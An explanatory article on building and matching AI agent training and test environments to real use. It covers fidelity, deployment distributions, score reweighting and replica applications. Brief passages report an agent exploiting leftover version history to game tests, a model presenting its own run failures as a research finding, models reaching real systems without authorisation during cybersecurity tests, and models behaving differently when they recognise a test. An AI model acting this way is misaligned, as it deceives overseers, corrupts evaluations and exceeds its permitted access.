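# How training and test environments for AI agents are matched to real use

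## What an agent environment is and what it has to match

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to handle email, manage calendars, edit documents, click through websites and write code. Developers train and test these agents in environments, which are copies or simulations of the applications the agents will use.

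Agents practise on copies of applications because the real ones are poorly suited to it. *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues on building such copies, describes three problems with practising on software behind a login, such as mail, banking and health records. Every attempt writes to somebody's real account, nothing resets between attempts, and the true state of the system is hidden behind the screen. A copy solves these problems, but what an agent learns in the copy, or how well it performs there, carries over to the real application only as far as the two resemble each other.

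### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that output into actions. Ordinary software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, details of the local setting (such as the current folder) and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which either writes a final message to the user or produces a tool call, a structured request to act on or read from outside software. The software carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which can take hundreds of calls. Because the prompt grows at every step and a model can only process so much text at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when the history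 passes a set length.

A user might ask an office assistant agent to move Tuesday's client meeting to Thursday afternoon, change the date in the shared project plan, and email the client the new time. The agent might search the calendar for the meeting, read Thursday's entries, find two o'clock taken and move the meeting to three. It might then open the plan, replace the date, look up the client's address and send the email. The complete attempt, made up of about seven tool calls and a short message telling the user that everything is done, is called a rollout.

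The harness is the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its working notes and other state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the relationship as "Agent = Model + Harness".

The equation means that nobody can test the model alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. The score rose to 95% after staff fixed grading bugs and unclear tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness. The model was the same throughout, but the harness's share of the gain is unknown because the changes came together. Anthropic advises that the agent under test should work roughly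 as the agent in production does, so the harness is one of the things a test has to match.

### The parts of an environment

Pandya and colleagues define an environment as a tuple, or ordered list, of five parts (S, A, T, O, D0), each with a counterpart in the meeting example.

| Part | Meaning | In the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| S, the states | Every condition the stored data could be in | All possible contents of the calendars, the plan with its sharing rights, and the mailboxes |
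| A, the actions | What the agent can do | Search the calendar, move an event, edit the plan, send a message |
| T, the transition rule | What each action changes | Moving the meeting frees Tuesday's slot and fills Thursday's for everyone invited; an edit to a read-only plan fails with an error |
| O, the observations | What the agent sees of the state | Search results, the open page of the plan, an error message |
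| D0, the starting data | The contents of the database before the first action | The Tuesday meeting, a rival appointment on Thursday at two, a plan that gives the old date in two places |

This design treats the database as the state and the screen as only a view of it. Resets are therefore exact, because restoring the starting database, D0, restores the whole state. Success can also be checked against the database. If the agent reports that it moved a meeting but the calendar still has it on Tuesday, the agent failed, whatever the confirmation page showed.

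Resetting the environment between attempts matters because an agent can use what earlier attempts left behind. Anthropic found that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Pandya and colleagues avoid this by giving every rollout its own copy of the database.

The agent never sees the whole state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) therefore treats an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The agent chooses its next action a based on the history h of what it has done and seen so far, since it cannot observe the true state s. Its policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action given that history. In the example, an agent that reads only the first page of the plan cannot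 know that the old date appears again on page three.

Some of what the agent cannot see is not in any database. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) counts the user's preferences as part of the hidden state and the user's messages as observations. For example, the user might never take client meetings after four. An environment whose state is only the application's data omits this preference unless its builder adds a simulated user who has it and can answer questions about it.

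*ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates environments automatically, suggests that all this is feasible to build because the implementation can be small. Conversation is free text, so an agent can get into an effectively endless range of situations, but the state in that system is just the contents of a few mock databases. The data loaded at startup completely determines those contents.

Authors disagree about where scoring belongs. Li and colleagues put a reward function inside the environment, while Pandya and colleagues keep scoring outside it and give each task a goal in plain language and a reference result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, note that people use "environment" and "task" differently and that the line between them is somewhat fuzzy. Keeping the two separate is more convenient because one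 spreadsheet clone can support hundreds of tasks. A task then consists of a goal, a starting state and a standard for success, and a grader is the program, model or person that applies the standard to a rollout.

### Three ways of acting

An agent can reach a calendar through a programming interface, a browser or the whole desktop. To move a meeting through the programming interface, it calls a function with the meeting's identifier and new time. In a browser, it reads the page, clicks and types. According to Anthropic, working from the page's underlying structure is fast but takes up a lot of text, while screenshots are slower but more compact. On the desktop, the agent works from screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate any program a person can, including old office software.

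The loop is the same in all three cases. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, can give the model 14 desktop actions as tools, alongside its tools for files, commands and web search. But the interface changes where the agent can go wrong. To pass a date to a function, the agent writes a few characters, while on a web page it may have to page through a pop-up calendar. Pandya and colleagues describe a booking site on which agents could not reliably work the control for the number of guests. The agents left it at its default without noticing, and failed every task that depended on it. A human tester would have set the number easily. So a high score on calendar tasks done through clean functions is weak evidence of how well an agent will do when it has to click through a web calendar.

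### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an environment reproduces the real system, and it can be split into four kinds. Fidelity of appearance covers layout, wording and controls. Fidelity of behaviour means that, as Pandya and colleagues put it, "controls, permissions and errors follow the product's logic". Fidelity of stored state covers whether the environment holds a realistic amount of data and keeps it consistent, so that a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars. Fidelity of tasks is how closely the goals set in the environment resemble those of real users.

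An environment can do well on one of these and badly on another. A mail clone can look perfect and display "Message sent" while nothing arrives in the client's inbox, so an agent trained on it would get false feedback. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there is "a large amount of useless bad environments out there", because people have a model write a buggy website and don't improve it. Better environments are expensive. Barber and Denain cite around $20,000 for an ordinary website replica, and one of their interviewees put a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000.

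An environment doesn't have to copy everything. Pandya and colleagues judge completeness by whether the environment supports the workflows the tasks require. For the meeting example, a calendar clone needs invitations but can omit the video-call button. They also give up some realism on purpose by keeping the date and data fixed, so that a task means the same thing on every rollout. How much appearance matters depends on the agent, since one that works by calling functions never sees the page.

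Li and colleagues note that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct but have done much less work on measuring its fidelity. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to separate the parts of fidelity. They forecast how a new model would behave in use, then distinguished errors caused by mismatches in the environment from errors caused by mismatches in the conversations they had started from. Most of the largest errors came from the environment.

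### On-distribution testing

The deployment distribution is the mix of tasks, users, data and tools that an agent meets in real use, with their frequencies. An on-distribution evaluation tests the agent on cases drawn from that mix or built to match it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) turns the mismatch into a number. Let J_dep(A) be agent A's average score over deployment tasks and J_eval(A) its average over the test's tasks. The discrepancy is

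η = sup |J_dep(A) − J_eval(A)|,

where "sup" takes the largest gap over all the agents under consideration, meaning the current one and any that might replace it.

To see why the largest gap matters, suppose that 80% of real requests involve one application and 20% involve three, as the meeting request does, but the test's designers reversed those proportions to make the test hard.

| | One application | Three applications | Average in deployment | Average on the test |
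|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| Agent B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 81% |

The discrepancy is 21 points, which comes from agent A. Worse, the test ranks the agents in the wrong order, so a developer who trusted it would ship the agent that fails more users. This would happen even if every application in the test were a perfect replica.

The same environment can be used for both training and testing. Barber and Denain list three uses: reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the attempts that scored well; benchmarking; and collecting successful rollouts for the model to imitate. Training and testing should use different tasks, however. An agent that has trained on the meeting task may have learned only that the second date is on page three, in which case its success is weak evidence that it can handle the next user's plan. Pandya and colleagues therefore released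 only test tasks with their public environments and kept some date picker designs out of training.

For conduct, the danger is subtler. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained an Anthropic model on ethical dilemmas much like those in one of the company's own tests. Misconduct on that test fell. On a separate automated audit it did not. The training had mostly damaged the test as a warning sign. (When Kutasov and colleagues call material "out-of-distribution" they mean unlike the test, which is a different thing from unlike deployment.)

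### Ability and conduct

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) starts from the premise that a developer needs to know both what a model can do and how it is likely to behave. In the meeting example, ability is whether the agent can do all three jobs, and conduct is what it does when the plan turns out to be read-only. It might tell the user, claim to have made the change, or look for a way around the permission.

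A designer who wants to find the limits of an agent's ability can reasonably pick tasks harder than most real ones, but measuring how often it misbehaves requires many tasks in their real proportions. A representative test of 500 requests will miss a lapse that occurs once in 3,000 about 85% of the time. Developers have mostly used prompts chosen to provoke failure, which Williams and colleagues still consider crucial for rare and severe risks. But these prompts are a poor guide to how often failures occur, and a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

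### From toy pages to simulated companies

The early environments were simple. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) presented a platform on which agents carried out web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, consisted of small artificial pages with one short task each, such as pressing the right button or filling in a form. Even these tasks were hard to learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explained that in tasks like booking a flight, a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence, so an agent may never reach a success it can learn from. WebShop (2022) simulated a shop, and Mind2Web (2023) used saved snapshots of real websites. The snapshots looked like the real sites but could not respond, so researchers could only compare each proposed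 click with the one a person had made.

*WebArena* (2023) combined realism with working software. Its designers hosted complete websites on their own machines, using open-source code that underlies many real sites and data imported from real counterparts. One task asks the agent to find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a file in a code repository. Several successors followed in 2024. OSWorld extended the approach to a full desktop and used scripts to inspect files, settings and databases after each task. WorkArena used the commercial business platform ServiceNow, and AppWorld had agents write code that called the programming interfaces of simulated everyday apps. In τ-bench, a language model played a customer of a shop or an airline while the agent worked under the company's policy, and the grader checked the final database.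 TheAgentCompany simulated a small software firm with a chat server and colleagues played by language models.

Over these years appearance, behaviour and stored state all improved a good deal, but the tasks improved less. *AlphaEval* (2026) objects that benchmark designers usually base tasks on finished work, such as resolved software issues or archived web sessions, which gives the tasks clear requirements and fixed measures of success. A real user is more likely to write "can we push the client thing, Thursday's better" without mentioning the project plan. The *AlphaEval* team instead went to companies that already run agents in their core business and built its tasks from what those companies needed.

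## Finding out what deployed agents are asked to do

To build a test that matches real use, a developer first needs to estimate what deployed agents are asked to do and how often. These estimates usually come from the product's own logs, surveys of people who build or use agents, official statistics on occupations, or interviews with experts. Estimates from these sources are quite different, mostly because each source leaves out something different.

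### Product logs

Usage logs are the most direct source because they record requests in users' own words and show how often each kind occurs. A developer can also replay logged conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a handful of labs hold the data on real use. Without access to that data, outsiders can read the analyses the labs publish, which often address the labs' own questions, or study public datasets, which skew towards casual use.

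For agents in general, the best recent figures come from OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of the coding agent Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it grew fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reported more than five million weekly users in June. Developers were still the largest group, but about 20% of users were knowledge workers, who mainly wanted documents such as reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

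OpenAI added that the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Such uneven growth quickly makes logs outdated. If developers increased by 10% a month and knowledge workers by 30%, the knowledge workers' share would rise from 20% to about 40% in six months, and a test built on the old logs would give them about half the weight they should have.

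A deeper problem is that logs record only the tasks users already trust agents with. Suppose a firm has 100 coding jobs and 100 legal jobs, and its staff hand 80 of the coding jobs and 10 of the legal ones to an agent. About 89% of the logged jobs will be coding, although the firm has equal numbers of each.

Something similar seems to happen in science. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Scientists used it most where the model already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The study used a language model to judge how capable AI is at each task, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). For the fifth of tasks where AI was judged most capable, use of Claude was two to four times what would be expected from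 the time researchers spend on them. Scientists hardly used it for the fifth where AI was judged least capable, which included most physical work.

Logs omit the tasks people don't give the agent. They are still the right record for estimating how well an agent serves its current users, because those tasks aren't part of current deployment. But logs are a poor guide to what to train on next, because a developer who trains only on logged tasks will mostly improve what the agent already does well, which brings in more of the same requests.

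Logs also differ between products, even for one profession. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) that data analysis made up 33.7% of the scientists' sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. But Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The two studies count different units and use different categories, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on a competitor's logs could easily build a test that doesn't match how people use its own product.

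### Surveys and interviews

Surveys can cover many companies at once. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. But the main survey results rest on only the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot.

Those systems covered 26 fields. Technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%) were the most common, and some systems belonged to more than one field. Over 90% served people rather than other software, and about half served the company's own employees. About 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In interviews, one team described an agent that prepared requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, and another described one that helped software engineers triage incidents. Teams said they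 deployed internally first because mistakes there did less harm and staff could catch them.

The survey counts each system once, though, so it doesn't measure how requests are distributed in deployment. About 43% of the systems served hundreds of users, while 26% served tens of thousands to over a million a day. A developer therefore can't infer much from the 44% figure for finance about how many requests concern finance. Pan and colleagues recruited through Berkeley events, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The ten-step figure is probably the most outdated, given how quickly long tasks have grown on Codex since the survey.

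Interviews with experts are better at bringing out requirements that nobody has written down. *AlphaEval* turned the needs of seven companies into 94 formal tasks and revised them through repeated checks. The best combination of model and harness scored 64.41 out of 100, but performance ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The average therefore depends heavily on how many tasks come from each field, and seven companies are too few to establish what that mix should be.

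Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A list of tasks based on how people worked before they had agents may miss these uses. Because all the companies already used Claude, the interviews provide little evidence about the tasks that keep other companies from adopting it.

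Different sources have different gaps, so combining them helps. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) used one list of scientific tasks to sort both 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and survey responses from over 600 scientists. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output, both of which a developer could miss by reading only the chat logs.

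### Occupational statistics and the tilt towards programming

Occupational statistics cover work whether or not anyone gives it to an agent, so they are a useful check on logs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used them in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* to examine 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They started with O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. They had a language model match each of 10,288 sampled benchmark tasks to the fields of work and the skills it involved, then compared the results with employment and pay across 1,016 occupations. In a check on 90 examples, agreement between two human annotators and the model was about 90%.

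The benchmarks concentrated overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, mainly programming, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that people largely carry out on computers got very little attention:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also covered skills unevenly. They focused on getting information and working with computers, and hardly tested interacting with other people, which pervades most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designers favouring tasks that are easy to state and easy to check automatically.

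Wang and colleagues stopped sampling a benchmark when further tasks added little variety, so WorkArena's 16,833 tasks count as 300. The shares therefore describe the range of tasks that designers have built, not how often developers run each test. Public benchmarks are also only a proxy for labs' private training environments.

Employment is also an imperfect target, because it measures what people are paid to do, not what they would give to an agent. A set of tests full of programming seems much more reasonable when compared with Codex's users, most of whom were developers in June. The shift in who uses Codex suggests that the gap Wang and colleagues found will matter more over time.

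In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose test domains by share of GDP or by O*NET. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a leading model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 areas, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. The benchmark is a sensible way to track the most expensive models, but a company selling an office assistant to estate agents would learn almost nothing from it.

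### Reweighting a test

With an estimate of the deployment distribution in hand, a developer can sometimes correct an existing test instead of building a new one. The idea is to make each test case count by its deployment frequency divided by its test frequency. Let p(x) be the share of task type x in deployment and q(x) its share in the test. Each case of that type gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

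and the estimated deployment score over n test cases is

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) sᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded on case i and 0 if it failed. Here is an invented example:

| Task type | Share of test | Success rate | Share of deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 90% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Browsing | 20% | 60% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Email | 10% | 40% | 50% | 5 |

The plain test score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 79. The reweighted score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 56. The model is the same in both cases, so the 23-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

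Weighting the score this way makes it noisier. If only ten of the test's 100 cases are email, one extra success on an email case moves the weighted score by five points. Weighting raises the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to shift the result, from about 3.7 points to about 8.4. A new test of 100 cases in the deployment proportions would bring it down to about 4.6. So when the weights get large, it is usually better to write more email tasks.

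Reweighting cannot correct for tasks the test lacks. Suppose 10% of real requests concern calendars and email makes up 40% instead of 50%, but the test has no calendar tasks. Then q is zero for calendars, so the weight is undefined, and there are no calendar results to apply it to. Coding, browsing and email contribute 18 + 18 + 16 = 52 points. The true score could be anything from 52, if the agent fails every calendar request, to 62, if it never fails one. A developer could scale up the other weights, which gives about 58, but this assumes that calendar requests go as well as the average of the rest. Legal tasks are nearly absent from the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' analysis, making up 0.3% of the examples, or roughly 60 in total.

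### Wording is part of the distribution

The formula also assumes that the agent does equally well on a task type in the test and in deployment. This assumption can be wrong even when the application and the goal are identical, because users word their requests differently from test designers.

Calendar Gym is a simulated calendar service built by Turing, a company that supplies training environments. In one scenario, the agent has to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports 89% success when the request included the calendar's identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in natural language. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) restates these figures as roughly 90% and 40%.

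The desired end state doesn't change with the wording. A grader can query the database to see whether Alice now has permission to edit the calendar "bob-projects". But with the natural description, the agent first has to work out which of Bob's calendars the user means. Agents took the first match without checking it, looked up the same thing repeatedly, or made up identifiers. Of 500 failed tool calls in the wider tests, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments, and 23% used the wrong tool.

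Real users rarely know a calendar's identifier. If a test split its requests evenly between identifiers and natural descriptions, an agent with Turing's success rates would score 65%. If 95% of real requests used natural descriptions, it would succeed on about 43% of them. This gap comes from a single scenario, and other tasks may well show a smaller one, but it is still a good reason to take wording from logs where possible. O*NET, for example, lists "prepare adjusting journal entries" among accountants' tasks, but few accountants would word a request to an assistant that way.

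### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by testing agents on its own work. Epoch AI did this in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned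 no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A high rank on a general index is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a particular employer's work.

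Epoch is a small research organisation, so its tasks resemble the work done at Epoch and at few other employers. The set doesn't cover all of Epoch's work either. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also leaves out work that agents do well, so the average score probably understates how they would do across everything Epoch's staff need done.

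## Building email, document and web applications for agents

Once developers know what users ask agents to do, they need somewhere for an agent to attempt those tasks thousands of times. For email, calendars and most other office software, they almost always build a copy of the application rather than use the real one. They fill the copy with data and restore it to its starting condition before every attempt.

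### Why training rarely uses live accounts

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of attempts. Pandya and colleagues ran 128 rollouts at each step of training and reported their result after 50 steps, which comes to 6,400 rollouts of up to 50 turns each. That was a small run on five environments. They compare live sites with their own rebuilt applications on five requirements:

| Requirement | Live site | Rebuilt application |
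|---|---|---|
| Exact reset | Impossible, because listings, dates and layouts keep changing | Restore the database from a snapshot |
| Many attempts | Sites slow down or block automated traffic | Run many copies in parallel |
| Trustworthy reward | The database is out of reach, so a second model has to judge success from screenshots | Compare the outcome with a reference taken from the database |
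| Stability | A redesign can change what a task means halfway through training | The data stay fixed, so the task means the same thing every time |
| Safety of destructive actions | Mistakes hit real accounts, often irreversibly | Throw the damaged copy away |

Blocking is the most immediate obstacle. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes Div Garg, whose start-up builds replicas of well-known sites. He said training means running thousands of agents at the same time, and "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked". In Pandya and colleagues' results on WebVoyager, a test that uses live public sites, the base model scored 66.5% through a browser service that gets around bot blocks and 50.9% without it. Nearly 16 points therefore depended on whether the sites blocked the agent, and a reward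 that noisy would be poor for training.

Live sites also change, and Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* points out that an overnight interface update can turn a correct rollout into a misleading example. It adds that an untrained agent clicks at random and may delete data or buy a $5,000 item. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, treats it as non-negotiable that an agent able to take real actions must train on a sandboxed copy or a mock back end, never on the live system, because an agent exploring during training may press a delete button ten thousand times.

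A copy of an application protects outside systems only if it is isolated from them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

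Live sites are still useful because nobody can rebuild the whole variety of the web, and searching a public site does little harm. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used live sites for tasks that needed no login. They built six replicas, including email and calendar, for tasks that needed a login or involved irreversible steps. On the live sites, a language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. A filter checked each question first and stopped the rollout if the agent was about to take a step such as registering an account or completing a purchase.

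### How Echoverse builds an application

Microsoft Research published Echoverse in July 2026. In its pipeline, coding agents do nearly all the construction while people supervise. Pandya and colleagues call an environment together with its tasks and grader a "world". The example below is a calendar world, but the details of its tasks and faults are invented.

People start by writing a handful of seeds, which are short descriptions of scenarios, tasks, features and skills that a model is known to lack. One seed might describe moving a client meeting when the afternoon is nearly full. The pipeline expands the seeds into a specification, which it then compiles into claims that a machine can check. For a calendar application, the claims might be that a user can move an event to a free slot, that the move appears in every guest's calendar, and that someone with read-only access gets an error.

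Agents generate the application itself only after this. It consists of a database, a back end that carries out actions and an interface that runs in the browser. Other agents test each claim by operating the interface and reading the database. When claims fail, a third group of agents sorts the failures by probable cause, and a fourth makes the repairs. Sorting first saves a lot of work. If 40 calendar tasks fail because the save button drops the time zone, one repair fixes them all. The repairing agent then checks its fix and undoes it if it has broken something else.

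A world moves on to the next phase only when at least 95% of its claims pass and it has no serious faults. The pipeline records what still fails and separates serious faults from minor risks.

Next, agents write tasks about records that exist in the finished database. For example, "move a meeting" becomes "move Tuesday's call with Dana Ortiz to the first free hour on Thursday". A database query supplies the correct outcome. Checking agents assess whether the people and events in the task exist, whether anyone would plausibly want the task done, whether the stated difficulty fits the work, and whether the application can do it.

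For this feasibility check, the agent can read the application's source code and query its database as well as click through the interface, so it can distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. Keeping only the tasks that a strong model solves would be easier, but it would discard every task beyond that model's ability and shape the collection around its strengths. Checking and repair continue until at least 95% of the remaining tasks pass. During repairs, agents may reword a task but may not reduce what it requires.

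Some faults can still pass the 95% threshold, and the checking agents may overlook the same faults as the agents that built the application. For example, the first version of the booking world contained the guest-count control that agents could not operate.

### The mail, calendar and chat worlds

Echoverse has ten worlds that each cover a full application and two that each drill a single kind of control, one for date pickers and one for nested filters. Three of the ten cover office communication. In the counts below, a table holds one kind of record, such as contacts, and a row is one record.

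| World | Tables | Rows | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echomail | 13 | 5,200 | 1,100 emails in 1,100 threads, 170 labels, 374 contacts |
| Echocalendar | 13 | 2,200 | 196 events, 102 folders, 374 contacts |
| Echochat | 15 | 34,700 | 188 channels, 1,300 workspaces, 3,200 users |

This is enough data that an agent usually has to search instead of reading everything. But if there are about as many threads as emails, the average thread has barely more than one message, so an agent gets little practice at working out who agreed to what over a long exchange. Echochat has far more workspaces than channels, so if each channel belongs to one workspace, as in Slack, most workspaces have no channels. The published counts may also contain errors, since those for the banking world list more transactions than rows.

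None of the ten worlds is a word processor or a spreadsheet. For documents, builders can often run the real program, which is easier than building a copy. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents work on a real desktop with programs such as the office suite LibreOffice and the mail program Thunderbird, alongside web services that the test's designers control. The local programs behave exactly as they do in ordinary use, and builders can reset them by restoring their files.

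Shared documents are harder to simulate because they have access rights and revision histories. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a simulated organisation with mail, chat, calendars and files, in which a language model writes documents with several revisions and a defined audience for each. The generator links every document mentioned in a task to an exact revision and to the data behind it, and rejects the whole build if any link fails. In such a workplace, an agent could make the realistic mistake of taking a date from an old version of the project plan.

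### What makes a world deep

Pandya and colleagues call a world deep when its environment supports every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish through the interface, and each workflow leaves an effect in the data precise enough to check. They break this down into five properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example in a calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fidelity | Controls, permissions and errors work as they do in the product | A guest without editing rights cannot move the meeting |
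| Coherent state | A change appears everywhere it should | A guest who accepts an invitation shows as attending in the organiser's calendar |
| Workflow depth | An early choice limits what can happen later | Choosing a small room rules out inviting 20 people |
| Authoritative verification | The data determine success, whatever the screen shows | The event's stored time is now Thursday at three |
| Domain value | The workflow is worth improving | People often reschedule meetings |

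The first four are things a builder has to construct, while domain value is a reason for choosing one workflow over another.

This definition is useful because a builder can test whether a world meets it. But depth is relative to the list of tasks, so builders still need to find out what users want. A calendar world could fully support every task on its list and still omit recurring meetings across time zones, which users might ask for every day.

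Amazon AGI Lab lists five requirements for a training environment: realism, explorability, plentiful and varied data, correct graders and stable infrastructure. The two lists overlap a lot, but explorability partly conflicts with building only what the tasks need. Amazon AGI Lab warns that if an environment is too simple, with buttons that do nothing, the agent learns a single "happy path" and fails as soon as it encounters real-world noise. Real menus are full of options that are wrong for the task. A calendar app without the features its tasks don't use lacks most of those wrong options, so the agent gets less practice at recovering from mistakes.

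### One company or a thousand applications

Surge AI's Corecraft simulates the customer support operation of a fictional online shop for computer parts. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a single coherent company with over 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties, stock levels and promotions. An agent works on these records through 23 tools and never sees a screen. Answering one customer may mean tracing links from the order to the product, its compatibility rules, its warranty and any current promotion. Experts wrote the tasks and the grading standards.

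Corecraft's data is closely connected, and its tasks come from people who know the work. But it lacks variety because everything happens in one shop, and it gives agents no practice with clicking and typing. The expert work is presumably expensive too. Surge AI sells training environments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of realism is worthwhile. Mehta and colleagues did not compare Corecraft with a simplified version of itself, so it isn't clear which of its features matter.

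At the other extreme, *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, which was used to generate 1,000 environments as code. Starting from 100 popular domain names, a language model invented 1,000 scenarios, such as a shop or a travel service, and ten tasks for each. It then created a database with the tables those tasks needed, added sample records, and wrote tools for reading and changing them. If code crashed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

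The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, but only 129 records across 18.5 tables. With about seven records per table, an agent can often read a whole table at once and has little need to search carefully. The environments have no login steps, and Wang, Xu and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on clicking or moving between pages.

Many of the environments also have bugs. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They classified 14% and 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of bugs. Most of the bugs were minor, such as a failure to handle an empty field. During training, only about 4% of rollouts ended in an environment error.

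| | Echoverse | Corecraft | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 12 | 1 | 1,000 |
| The agent acts through | A browser | 23 tools | About 35 tools in each |
| Data | About 2,000 to 4 million rows in each full application | Over 2,500 records | About 129 records in each |
| Main gain | Workflows tested through a realistic interface | Connected records and expert tasks | Variety at very low cost |
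| Main sacrifice | Few applications, each needing a lot of repair | One business, no screen | Thin data, frequent bugs, no screen |

How much each of these sacrifices matters depends on the agent. Leaving out the screen does little harm if the agent only calls functions, but an agent that works in a browser would be training for the wrong job.

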